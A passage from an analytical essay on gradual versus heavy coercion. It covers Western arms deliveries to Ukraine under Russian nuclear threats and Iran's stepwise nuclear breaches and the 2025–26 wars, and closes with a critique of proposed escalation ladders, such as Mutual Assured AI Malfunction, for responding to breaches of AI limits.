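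Russia's responses mostly fit this account. Moscow called the delivery of F-16s "an unacceptable escalation", but it did not attack NATO when the jets arrived. In September 2024 Putin warned that long-range strikes into Russia would mean that NATO countries were "at war with Russia". Ukraine began the strikes in November. Russia responded by firing the Oreshnik, an experimental missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at the city of Dnipro. The missile had a conventional warhead, and Moscow had notified Washington in advance.

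Allison analyses these steps using Alexander George's idea of improvised ground rules, which limit a conflict by weapon, target, participant or place. Western governments relaxed most of their rules over three years but kept a few. NATO soldiers did not openly fight in Ukraine, NATO did not enforce a no-fly zone, and nobody used NATO airfields to attack the Russian army.

Allison thinks American warnings against nuclear use were essential, but judges American policy overcautious "certainly from early 2023". He argues that the slow deliveries of 2023 and 2024 helped Russia turn the conflict into a war of attrition that favoured it. The date is sensible, because by early 2023 Western governments had watched Russia absorb the HIMARS strikes and two large defeats, which gave them better reason to doubt Russia's next warning. But Allison also says that nobody can connect threats to decisions without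 the records of those decisions, so it is hard to be sure how much caution was too much.

### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

The danger of Russian nuclear use was probably greatest while Ukraine was threatening to trap Russian troops west of the Dnipro. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, reports that American intelligence put the likelihood at "fifty percent or higher". *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, a news story on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, reports that the estimate was 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian soldiers in Kherson. The Russians withdrew across the river in November, so the estimate was never tested.

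Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee in 2022, heard that the United States had threatened to destroy Russian forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons if Russia used a nuclear one. His account, in Euromaidan Press' *US warned Russia it would "be very, very sorry" over 2022 nuclear use* (2026), is second-hand, but Poland's foreign minister described a similar threat in 2024. If they are right, the United States made one very large threat against nuclear use while arming Ukraine gradually, and the threat, rather than the gradual arming, may be why Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Bauer also thinks Ukraine might have won if the West had made different decisions about weapons in 2022.

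Pavlenko, the former intelligence chief, believes the scare was a deception. He told RBC-Ukraine that Russian intelligence identified Western agents and let them find documents about a possible nuclear strike in the Black Sea. He says the West suspended arms deliveries after the Kharkiv offensive. He may be right about the deception, but he offered no documents, and Ukraine had an interest in persuading its allies that Russia was bluffing. Western air defence systems arrived in November, so not all deliveries stopped. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" in autumn 2022 but that the West should not be "unnecessarily intimidated", NBC Bay Area reported.

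### Inferring success from a war that did not happen

Russia used no nuclear weapons and did not go to war with NATO, which fits both the view that caution worked and the view that the threats were empty. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, reviewed the main theories of why states do not use nuclear weapons and found that, without verifiable evidence, all could partly explain the outcome, though deterrence and an international taboo stood out. Allison adds pressure from China and India, neither of which wanted nuclear threats to become normal. Historians have the same difficulty explaining China's restraint in Vietnam.

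An invented example shows why a crisis that ends without nuclear use is weak evidence about whether the opponent's nuclear threats were serious. Suppose the opponent means its threats in 50 of 100 crises and is bluffing in the other 50. If cautious arming leads to nuclear use in 2 per cent of the serious cases, 49 of them end quietly, as do all 50 bluffs. An observer who sees a quiet ending should then put the chance that the threats were serious at 49 in 99, barely below the original 50 per cent. If bold arming leads to nuclear use in 20 per cent of the serious cases, 40 of them still end quietly, and the estimate falls only to 44 per cent. Caution would prevent nuclear use in nine of the 100 crises, but nobody could tell this from a single crisis.

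Other kinds of evidence could do more to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If Putin seriously considered nuclear use | If the threats were a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Kremlin records | Requests for strike options and reasons for rejecting them | Plans to frighten the West, with no orders to prepare a strike |
| Nuclear units | Crews taking warheads out of storage, perhaps secretly | Public exercises, with warheads left in storage |
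| Origin of the intelligence | Several independent sources, some unknown to Moscow | Sources that Russian intelligence controlled |
| Reaction to large, sudden steps | More alarm than after small steps | Little difference |

The Kremlin's records are closed. Allison finds no evidence that Russia was willing to use nuclear weapons, and describes it as cautious about steps such as pairing warheads with missiles. This suggests that Russia was bluffing, though Putin could have considered a strike without ordering preparations. CNN reported that Western agencies had intercepted lower-level Russian officials discussing a nuclear strike. They may have been seriously considering one, doing routine planning or speaking for the benefit of Western listeners.

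Ukraine's own attacks were the best tests of how Russia would respond to large, sudden steps. In August 2024 Ukraine's army invaded Russia's Kursk region without telling its allies beforehand, and Putin merely announced an "anti-terrorist" operation. In June 2025 its drones destroyed many Russian strategic bombers, and again Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. By then, at least, Russia would tolerate far more than its warnings implied. But losing a border district is much less serious than losing an army, so neither case shows what Putin would have done if Ukraine had surrounded his troops at Kherson.

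Even if the danger in 2022 was real, it would justify care about trapping the Russian army, but it would be a poor reason for waiting until 2024 to deliver fighter aircraft.

### The four questions

Sending arms in small steps probably did encourage Moscow to think it could outlast the West. Hamel argues that Russia's strategy depends on aid being late, fragmented or conditional. Washington must have strengthened Moscow's hope when it suspended military aid and intelligence sharing in March 2025, though the suspension was a political rupture rather than part of a plan to arm Ukraine gradually.

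Russia adapted in almost every way the critics describe, and the HIMARS case shows how quickly it could do so.

Heavier military aid at the start would probably have worked better, within the limits of Western stocks and training. The best moment was late 2022, when Russian defences were thin, but the nuclear risk was also highest then. The case for moving faster is stronger from early 2023, because the risk seemed lower and Russia was using the time well.

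Keeping NATO's own forces out of the fighting probably did prevent a wider war. Whether the slow release of weapons helped is unknown.

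## Iran, 2019–26: stepwise nuclear breaches and sudden bombing

From 2019, Iran gradually broke the limits in its nuclear agreement with the great powers, much as the West later crossed Russia's red lines in Ukraine. It announced most of the steps and said it would reverse them in return for sanctions relief. Israel and the United States eventually responded with sudden force, bombing Iran for twelve days in June 2025 and opening a much larger campaign on 28 February 2026 by killing its supreme leader. By December 2026, neither side had got what it wanted.

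### The limits of 2015

Reactor fuel usually contains a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises that share, using machines called centrifuges. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, Iran accepted limits on how far it would enrich uranium, how much it would keep and which centrifuges it would run. It also gave unusually wide access to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. In return, other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

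President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year while Britain, France and Germany looked for ways to keep trade going. In May 2019, just after Washington ended the last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop meeting its commitments in stages. He gave the Europeans 60 days to restore oil sales and banking.

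| Date | Iran's step | European and American response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the stockpile limit of 202.8 kg of uranium, and enriches to 4.5 per cent instead of 3.67 | Europeans urge Iran to reverse course, and Washington sanctions its foreign minister |
| September 2019 | Drops the limits on centrifuge research and installs faster models | France proposes a $15 billion credit line, which Washington does not support |
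| November 2019 | Restarts enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Europeans threaten to use the agreement's dispute procedure |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges | Europeans open the procedure but do not take it to the Security Council |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 per cent | Europeans protest, and the incoming Biden administration prepares to negotiate |
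| February 2021 | Ends the additional inspections | The IAEA negotiates a temporary arrangement that keeps its cameras running |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 per cent | Europeans express "grave concern", and talks in Vienna continue |
| June 2022 | Removes 27 IAEA cameras | The European Union circulates a final text for reviving the agreement, without success |
| November 2022 | Enriches to 60 per cent at Fordow too | Europeans condemn the step and in October 2023 keep sanctions that were due to lapse |
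| December 2024 | Greatly increases output of 60 per cent uranium | Europeans threaten to restore UN sanctions, and Trump tightens American ones, then opens talks in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Declares a new enrichment plant after the IAEA's board finds it in breach of its inspection obligations | Israel attacks on 13 June and the United States on 22 June |
| July 2025 | Suspends cooperation with the IAEA | Europeans start restoring UN sanctions on 28 August, and the sanctions return a month later |

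By May 2025 Iran had more than 9,200 kg of enriched uranium, about 45 times the limit, and well over 10,000 centrifuges. It had also removed the monitoring equipment the agreement required. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published that month, records that inspectors had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done at low enrichment levels, so the enrichment percentage is a misleading measure of how close Iran was to a bomb. For each kilogram of uranium-235, material at the permitted 3.67 per cent has already had nearly 60 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. That share rises to about 90 per cent for material enriched to 20 per cent, and about 97 per cent for material enriched to 60 per cent. Iran therefore completed far more of the work by going to 20 per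 cent in January 2021 than by later going from 20 to 60 per cent, though the later step caused more alarm.

### Iran as the coercer

Iran's first five announcements came about 60 days apart, each with an offer to reverse course if the Europeans met its demands. This is very close to Alexander George's gradual turning of the screw, with Iran as the coercer. Rouhani made a demand, set deadlines and warned that more steps would follow. His government told inspectors about its breaches because it wanted them to be seen.

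The pressure failed, partly because the Europeans could not do what Iran asked. Their companies feared American penalties more than they wanted Iranian business. Britain, France and Germany had set up a trade channel, INSTEX, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in 2020. Iran's small steps gave the Europeans time to look for a solution, but only Washington could provide one, and Trump regarded sanctions as his own means of coercion.

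Iran stopped following a regular timetable after January 2020, and its later steps often followed a hostile act. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, an attack widely attributed to Israel. Iran announced enrichment to 60 per cent two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant in April 2021. It took further steps in June 2022, November 2022 and December 2024, each time after the IAEA's board had censured it.

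Hardliners in Tehran had wanted a larger programme for years and may have welcomed the excuse, so this may not have been the spiral it looks like. The steps also strengthened Iran's bargaining position. The Biden administration took up negotiations soon after taking office, and the two governments came close to a deal in 2022 but never agreed on terms.

### Were the steps lawful and reversible?

Iran said it was using a right written into the agreement. Paragraph 26 records Iran's position that new sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The Europeans replied that they had kept their side of the agreement and that Iran had not properly used the dispute procedure. Iran answered that it had complained in 2018 without result.

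Iran's case is reasonable for its 2019 steps, since the United States had abandoned the agreement first and most of the relief Iran had bargained for had disappeared. Its case is weaker on the inspections it owed under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the US withdrawal did not affect. The IAEA board's June 2025 finding concerned undeclared nuclear material at old sites, which Iran could not justify under paragraph 26 of the agreement.

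The claim that the steps were reversible was true of the uranium, which Iran could have sent to Russia, as it had sent about 11 tonnes in December 2015. Iran could also have dismantled the new centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to build and run them. No one could have recreated the missing inspection records, so if Iran had returned to the agreement in 2025, inspectors would have had to estimate how many centrifuges it had made since 2021 and would have struggled to rule out a hidden store of a few hundred.

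### Which step could a stronger response have stopped?

A heavier threat would probably not have stopped any of Iran's steps in 2019. The United States was already using most of its economic sanctions, so it had little to add except force, and few governments would have supported bombing over uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. An offer to let Iran sell oil would have been more likely to work.

The Europeans did have one severe response. Under a procedure known as snapback, any party to the agreement could restore all the UN's sanctions on Iran, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. But snapback would have destroyed the agreement that the Europeans were trying to save. They judged it too severe for each small breach and did not use it until August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. The United States had tried to use it in August 2020, but most of the Security Council replied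 that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the agreement.

A different response would probably have had its best chance between January and April 2021, when Iran enriched to 20 per cent, reduced inspections and then enriched to 60 per cent. The breaches were clear by then and hard to justify by any civilian need. If the Europeans had threatened snapback while Washington offered to lift specific sanctions, Iran might have stopped at 20 per cent. The sabotage at Natanz suggests that severity alone would not have worked, because it did real damage and Iran then made its largest increase yet in enrichment level.

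A response tied to inspections might have been more useful than one tied to enrichment percentages. Keeping the cameras was a small concession for Iran, and the IAEA persuaded it to leave them running for more than a year. Once they were gone, nobody could be sure what Iran had built, which made every later dispute harder to resolve.

Iran did respect one limit by never producing a stock of weapons-grade uranium, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building a bomb. Most likely, it held back because it expected Israel or the United States to attack if it went further. This supports the case for making clear threats of heavy punishment, though Iran may also have preferred to stay just short of a bomb so that it could keep bargaining.

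### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA board's finding and two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. It killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists and attacked air defences, missile sites and nuclear plants. On 22 June the United States dropped fourteen of its largest conventional bombs on Fordow and Natanz and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan from a submarine. In response, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

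The American strikes were mostly brute force in Schelling's sense, like Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. According to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, the war destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the others. This set the programme back further than any gradual response had.

But the strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day Israel attacked, according to the Associated Press report *Iran increased stockpile of uranium enriched to near weapons-grade levels*, published by Ynet. By the agency's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month. Iran and the IAEA announced a plan in Cairo in September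 to restore inspections, but Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reports that by November Iran considered the plan void.

The return of UN sanctions did not help. The Europeans had offered to delay snapback for six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but Iran didn't meet those terms. After the bombing, more sanctions added fairly little to Iran's troubles, and it had lost much of its reason to show inspectors where the surviving uranium was. Disclosing those locations would also have exposed them to attack.

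The situation was worse a year later, in November 2026. The agency still had no access to any of the bombed sites, and it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let anyone inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

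### The opening of the 2026 war

The campaign that the United States called Operation Epic Fury began on the morning of 28 February 2026, again during negotiations between the United States and Iran. About 200 Israeli jets took part in what Israel described as its largest air operation. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, died at his compound in Tehran with several senior officials. American ships and bombers attacked missile bases, air defences and the headquarters of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. A missile also hit a girls' school in the town of Minab, where Iranian media reported 180 dead.

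The 2026 attack on Iran was the clearest test yet of decapitation. Saddam Hussein had survived the bombing of 1991, so the planners of Instant Thunder could still argue that the idea was sound. In 2026 the attackers killed Khamenei, Iran's leader, on the first day, but his government stayed in power. Iran launched its first missiles about two and a half hours after the attack began, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (Bucy, 2026) describes the old Tehran as gone. Different people do run it, but they have not been easier to coerce.

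Iran also widened the war at once, firing at Israel and at American bases around the Gulf and hitting airports, hotels and oil facilities in Arab states. War on the Rocks' *What's Going On In Iran?* (2026) explains the attacks on Arab states as an attempt to hurt countries that might press Washington to back down. In March Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas in peacetime. Iran had not done this during the shorter war of 2025.

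Washington's demands were inconsistent and hard to meet. Trump called for "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER" on 6 March and said three days later that the war was "very complete, pretty much". Later that month American officials sent a 15-point proposal that included an end to the nuclear programme, limits on missiles and the reopening of the strait. An article in Small Wars Journal makes the same criticism, arguing that because the United States justified the war at different times by Iran's nuclear work, its missiles, its allied militias and the need to restore deterrence, it could succeed militarily and still fail to coerce Iran.

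The timing of the attacks also undermined Schelling's condition that the target must be able to stop the harm by complying. Israel attacked just before a round of talks in 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked during talks in 2026. An Iranian leader who favoured a deal would have found it hard to argue that negotiating made the country safer.

### From ceasefire to blockade, and back to fighting

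On 5 April Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power stations and bridges unless it made a deal by the evening of the 7th. On the day of the deadline he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Within hours the two governments accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had arranged.

The ultimatum may have hastened the ceasefire, but two days later ships were still not getting through the strait. Iran claimed victory and kept control of the strait, and Trump called Iran's ten-point plan a workable basis for talks. In the Cuban missile crisis, a deadline also came with a concession, but Khrushchev removed his missiles.

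The next eight months alternated between pressure and negotiation:

- April: talks in Islamabad fail, and the United States blockades Iran's ports.
- 17 June: the two presidents sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. Washington eases some sanctions, and tanker traffic starts to recover, though it stays below the pre-war level, as Menon, Hilotin and colleagues, in *Trump questions NATO allies as US-Iran tensions shift with sanctions relief*, reported.
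- Late June: the two sides exchange strikes, then agree to stop.
- 7–8 July: the truce collapses after attacks by both.
- 15 July: the United States restores the blockade, and Iran attacks countries that host American forces, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026).
- August: Washington begins a wider campaign of sanctions, and Iran's currency falls to a record low.
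- September: attacks by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, severely reduce Saudi oil exports through the Red Sea.

On 4 December Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that more tankers had come under attack and that American forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week. The blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that the United States needed neither more bombing nor a deal, but he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

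Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz is incomplete. The US military says that in recent months it has guided more than 4,000 merchant ships carrying two billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf. Before the war, about that much oil passed through the strait in a hundred days. But the escorts are expensive and have not made the passage safe.

The war began with a very heavy attack but has become gradual. Since April the United States has added a blockade, limited strikes and successive rounds of sanctions, with pauses to see whether Iran would give in. Colin Powell's 1990 question about what happens on day six applied again. After the opening attack failed to produce an agreement, the United States could only invade, settle on worse terms or apply pressure in smaller steps.

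### How many missiles survived?

Iran's ballistic missiles were one of the campaign's main targets, and they are also the clearest measure of how far heavy bombing can disarm a prepared opponent. In May a blogger on military history, Secretary of Defense Rock (2026), in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, brought together the conflicting figures that had reached the press:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
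| President Trump | 18 or 19 per cent of Iran's missile capability remained |
| CIA assessment, reported by the *Washington Post* | About 70 per cent of the missiles and 75 per cent of the mobile launchers remained |
| *New York Times* report | Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait |

Frank Rose, a former American arms control official, later cited intelligence estimates of 1,500 to 2,500 surviving ballistic missiles.

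The CIA figures are more believable because Iran went on firing missiles after Trump's statement, and the agency had no obvious reason to make the campaign look worse than it was. Part of the gap may come from what each side counted. The CIA found that Iran had reopened nearly all its underground storage sites and repaired damaged missiles, which suggests that many bombs had blocked tunnel entrances without destroying what was inside. A launcher behind a collapsed entrance is unusable on the day of the raid but may be back in use a month later.

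Critics expect a slow campaign to allow this kind of adaptation, but Iran managed it during and just after a fast one. It had built the tunnels over many years, and it had eight months to prepare after the June war showed how Israel and the United States would attack. A supporter of heavy opening strikes could fairly say that February 2026 was the second blow, and that a single large campaign in June 2025 would have caught Iran less prepared, although the tunnels would have been there in June too.

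### Pape's escalation trap

Robert Pape thinks the war shows a pattern he calls the escalation trap. In *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict* (March 2026), he described two sides pushing each other deeper into a war that neither had sought, which is close to an ordinary spiral. He later made a stronger claim in *Eight for Eight* (2026), about a great power that strikes a weaker state to coerce it. The strike rallies the target and gives it new means to fight back, so the great power escalates to regain control, and each step leaves it worse off.

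The title refers to eight forecasts that Pape made from June 2025 onwards and now counts as correct.

| Pape's forecast | When he made it | Outcome | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing Fordow will lead to bombing aimed at overthrowing the regime, within about a year | June 2025 | It began in February 2026 | Israel had long wanted such a campaign |
| The regime will survive and Iran will take control of Hormuz | February 2026 | Iran closed the strait in March | Iran had threatened this for decades |
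| About six weeks of bombing will fail to coerce Iran | March | Ceasefire in April without the main concessions | Bombing usually fails when the target is not losing on the ground |
| A blockade will fail too | April | Iran has not yielded | Sanctions seldom win major concessions, though Iran did sign the June memorandum |
| Talks will collapse, and Iran will take the military initiative (two forecasts) | June | Both happened on 7 July | Neither side trusted the other |
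| The Houthis will stop Saudi oil exports, and Iran and its allies will squeeze oil exports generally (two forecasts) | July and August | Exports fell sharply in September | The second forecast largely repeats the first |

The first forecast is the most impressive because Pape explained in advance why the sequence would happen. He argued that the United States could not be sure bombing had eliminated Iran's enriched uranium, so fear of what had survived would draw it towards attacking the regime. The IAEA's long search for the missing uranium fits his explanation well.

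Getting all eight forecasts right is less impressive than it looks, because several of them overlap and Pape's earlier study of air campaigns had already given good reason to expect the bombing to fail. If there were really four independent forecasts, and a well-informed observer had an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right, that observer would get all four right 41 per cent of the time without any theory of an escalation trap. By comparison, someone guessing eight independent coin tosses would get them all right once in 256 attempts.

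The United States has also de-escalated more often than the theory implies. It stopped after twelve days in 2025, accepted a ceasefire in April 2026 and signed the memorandum in June. Pape's ninth forecast is that the United States will conduct limited ground operations in Iran, and he regards the two months after the November elections as the most dangerous. One month into that period, Trump was saying he had no need to resume the attacks.

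### Iran's losses, and judging too early

Other analysts put more weight on what Iran has lost. Small Wars Journal's *Iran in the Box* (2026), published a month into the war, treats the attacks on missiles, drones, ships, air defences and leaders as parts of one strategy. It argues that the campaign was meant to weaken Iran enough for Washington to constrain it for years, and never to topple the regime quickly. The threat to Iran's oil exports would provide extra leverage.

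The argument has held up only in part. The CIA's estimates undercut the part about missiles, and Iran found leverage of its own in the strait. But Iran has lost ships, air defences and experienced commanders that it cannot quickly replace, and its economy is in a very bad state. The United Arab Emirates, one of its main trading partners, suspended all trade with it in August. These losses may yet force concessions, as damage to Serbia's economy did in 1999 after weeks without apparent progress. Unlike Serbia, however, Iran can raise the price of oil.

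In April, after the first ceasefire, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, said it was "simply too soon to tell" whether the war had served American interests. That was sensible at the time. By December the United States had used intense bombing, a blockade and heavy sanctions without getting either an open strait or an account of the uranium, so the heavy opening can be said to have failed as quick coercion. Whether Iran will be weaker in five years is still unknown. In the Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?*, Ralph Peters warns that generalising from past bombing campaigns is at least as likely to mislead as to help, and his warning applies to this campaign too.

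### The better-alternative argument after 2026

Hy Rothstein explained the appeal of such campaigns in the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (3 November 2026). He argued that coercion promises the benefits of winning a war without the sacrifices. Air power makes it especially attractive to rich democracies that worry about casualties, because people see bombing as cheap and requiring little commitment.

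This appeal can work against the coercer. Critics of gradualism assume that a heavy opening shows resolve, but a target can also notice what the coercer holds back. In 2026 the United States bombed Iran heavily but did not invade, and its president faced November elections and voters unhappy about petrol prices. Iran could reasonably conclude that Washington was willing to bomb heavily but not to endure hardship for long. The war was expensive, at $29 billion by mid-May according to Secretary of Defense Rock, but Iran did not expect the United States to stop for lack of money.

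The United States and Israel were able to open with heavier force against Iran. No great power was willing to fight for Iran, and the two countries controlled the air within days and killed the leader they were targeting. These conditions were about as favorable to a heavy opening as critics of Rolling Thunder could have wanted. Yet the campaign had not worked by December 2026. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an article from the Brazilian research institute CEBRI, attributes this to a shift from deterrence to compellence that increased the burden on Washington while Iran adapted and escalated.

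The case doesn't show that heavy openings always fail, because the attackers were asking for a great deal. Horowitz and Reiter had already found that bombing works less often when the coercer wants new leaders. There was also no army on the ground for the aircraft to support, which is the main requirement in Pape's theory. Two days after the war began, O'Hanlon and Talmadge (2026), in *After the strike*, raised the issue of air power's record in overthrowing governments, while describing the 2025 strikes as successful. Those strikes were also heavy, but they had the narrower aim of destroying nuclear plants and at least partly achieved it.

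It is also unclear whether patience would have worked better. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by about 32 kg in the four weeks before Israel attacked in June 2025. More talks might have stopped this growth, or Iran might have used the time to produce more.

### The four questions

The mild responses to Iran's nuclear steps probably signaled weakness, or at least taught Iran which steps were safe. The Europeans threatened snapback for years before they used it. Iran's small steps neither made Washington doubt Iran's resolve nor frightened it into lifting sanctions. The heavy attack of 2026 did not convince Iran that the United States would outlast it.

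Iran adapted under both methods. It used the years of gradual breaches to improve its centrifuges and build up its uranium, and it reopened most of its missile sites within weeks of the April ceasefire. The governments opposing it adapted much less, and they still had no good response when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which it had talked about doing for decades.

A heavier response in early 2021 might have stopped enrichment at 20 per cent if it had come with an offer of sanctions relief. The heavier opening tried in 2026 did worse than its supporters expected. Washington's Gulf allies suffered much of the damage, which included a long disruption of the world's oil supply. By late June they had lost faith in American protection, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026).

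Restraint probably prevented a wider conflict in June 2025. The United States struck three sites and stopped, Iran gave warning before it retaliated, and the Strait of Hormuz stayed open. In 2026 the same governments fought without most of those limits, and the war spread to the Gulf states, Lebanon and the Red Sea. The two conflicts differed in aims as well as scale. In 2026 the Iranian regime was fighting for its survival, which gave it less reason to hold back. Still, few pairs of cases are as closely matched, and the comparison favours the defenders of restraint.

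## Proposed ladders of response to breaches of AI limits

The nuclear agreement with Iran set numerical limits that inspectors could check, so other governments knew when Iran had broken one. Nothing similar exists for AI. As of December 2026, no binding limit on AI development is in force between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so all plans for responding to a breach are proposals. Two detailed proposals use an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses from mildest to most severe.

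### What governments have agreed so far

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They made no binding agreement. Trump said he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

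Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Even if the agreement works, it covers only how armed forces use AI and leaves both countries free to build whatever systems they like.

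The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for global governance of AI, but his appeals do not bind any government.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The better-known proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state racing to build it would threaten its rivals, because it might keep control of the system and develop weapons that made their nuclear forces useless, or lose control and endanger everyone.

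Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in it, and they want governments to manage it deliberately.

The conduct they most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and design their own successors. States would leave ordinary AI services alone. If a rival went ahead with a dangerous project, the responses would rise in this order:

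1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is doing.
2. Covert sabotage of the project.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

They want each side to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and agreeing not to fortify AI projects against attack. They model this last proposal on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

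Only the threat in MAIM is deterrence, although the whole scheme is usually described that way. Once a project is under way, a state climbing the ladder is trying to make its rival stop, which is compellence and generally harder than deterrence. Sabotage and attacks on data centres are forms of denial because they damage the means of building superintelligence, while threats to unrelated targets are a form of punishment.

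### The reasoning of 1965

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, defended the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that if a rival pursues superintelligence at all costs, other states should use "escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort with the rival's activity" and show that they are willing to go further. Their proposal closely resembles that of the 1964 working group on Vietnam, which wanted bombing to influence Hanoi's will while keeping worse harm in reserve.

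Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that ignores the small steps will have confirmed its hostile intentions, which would justify more serious measures. Johnson's bombing pause in May 1965 was partly meant to justify escalation in the same way.

Similar reasoning could still lead to a different result. North Vietnam's factories contributed little to the war in the South, but an AI project can't continue without its computers. Hanoi would also have had to give up the cause it was fighting for, while a state could abandon an intelligence recursion and keep most of its AI industry.

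In one respect, though, MAIM is a weaker signal than Rolling Thunder was, because the first attacks on the ladder are covert and the victim might take them for ordinary technical faults. Washington's first missions over Laos in December 1964 failed as a signal for much the same reason. In reply to a related objection, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. Their argument holds for the damage, but a government that doesn't know it has been attacked can't learn from the attack that a rival is growing uncomfortable.

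### Thresholds that nobody can see

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025) is an early critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, others must be able to see the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is.

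An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. AI systems tend to improve at many tasks at once, so a company that wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Developers can't reliably predict a new system's abilities, and they can add more after the main training. A foreign government has to judge all this from a distance. The share of research done by AI also rises gradually, so this limit is ideal for salami tactics. Abecassis expects that no single increase would look like the one that crossed the line.

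The plan also relies on circular reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But to make a believable threat against a hidden project, a state first needs the information that inspections would provide.

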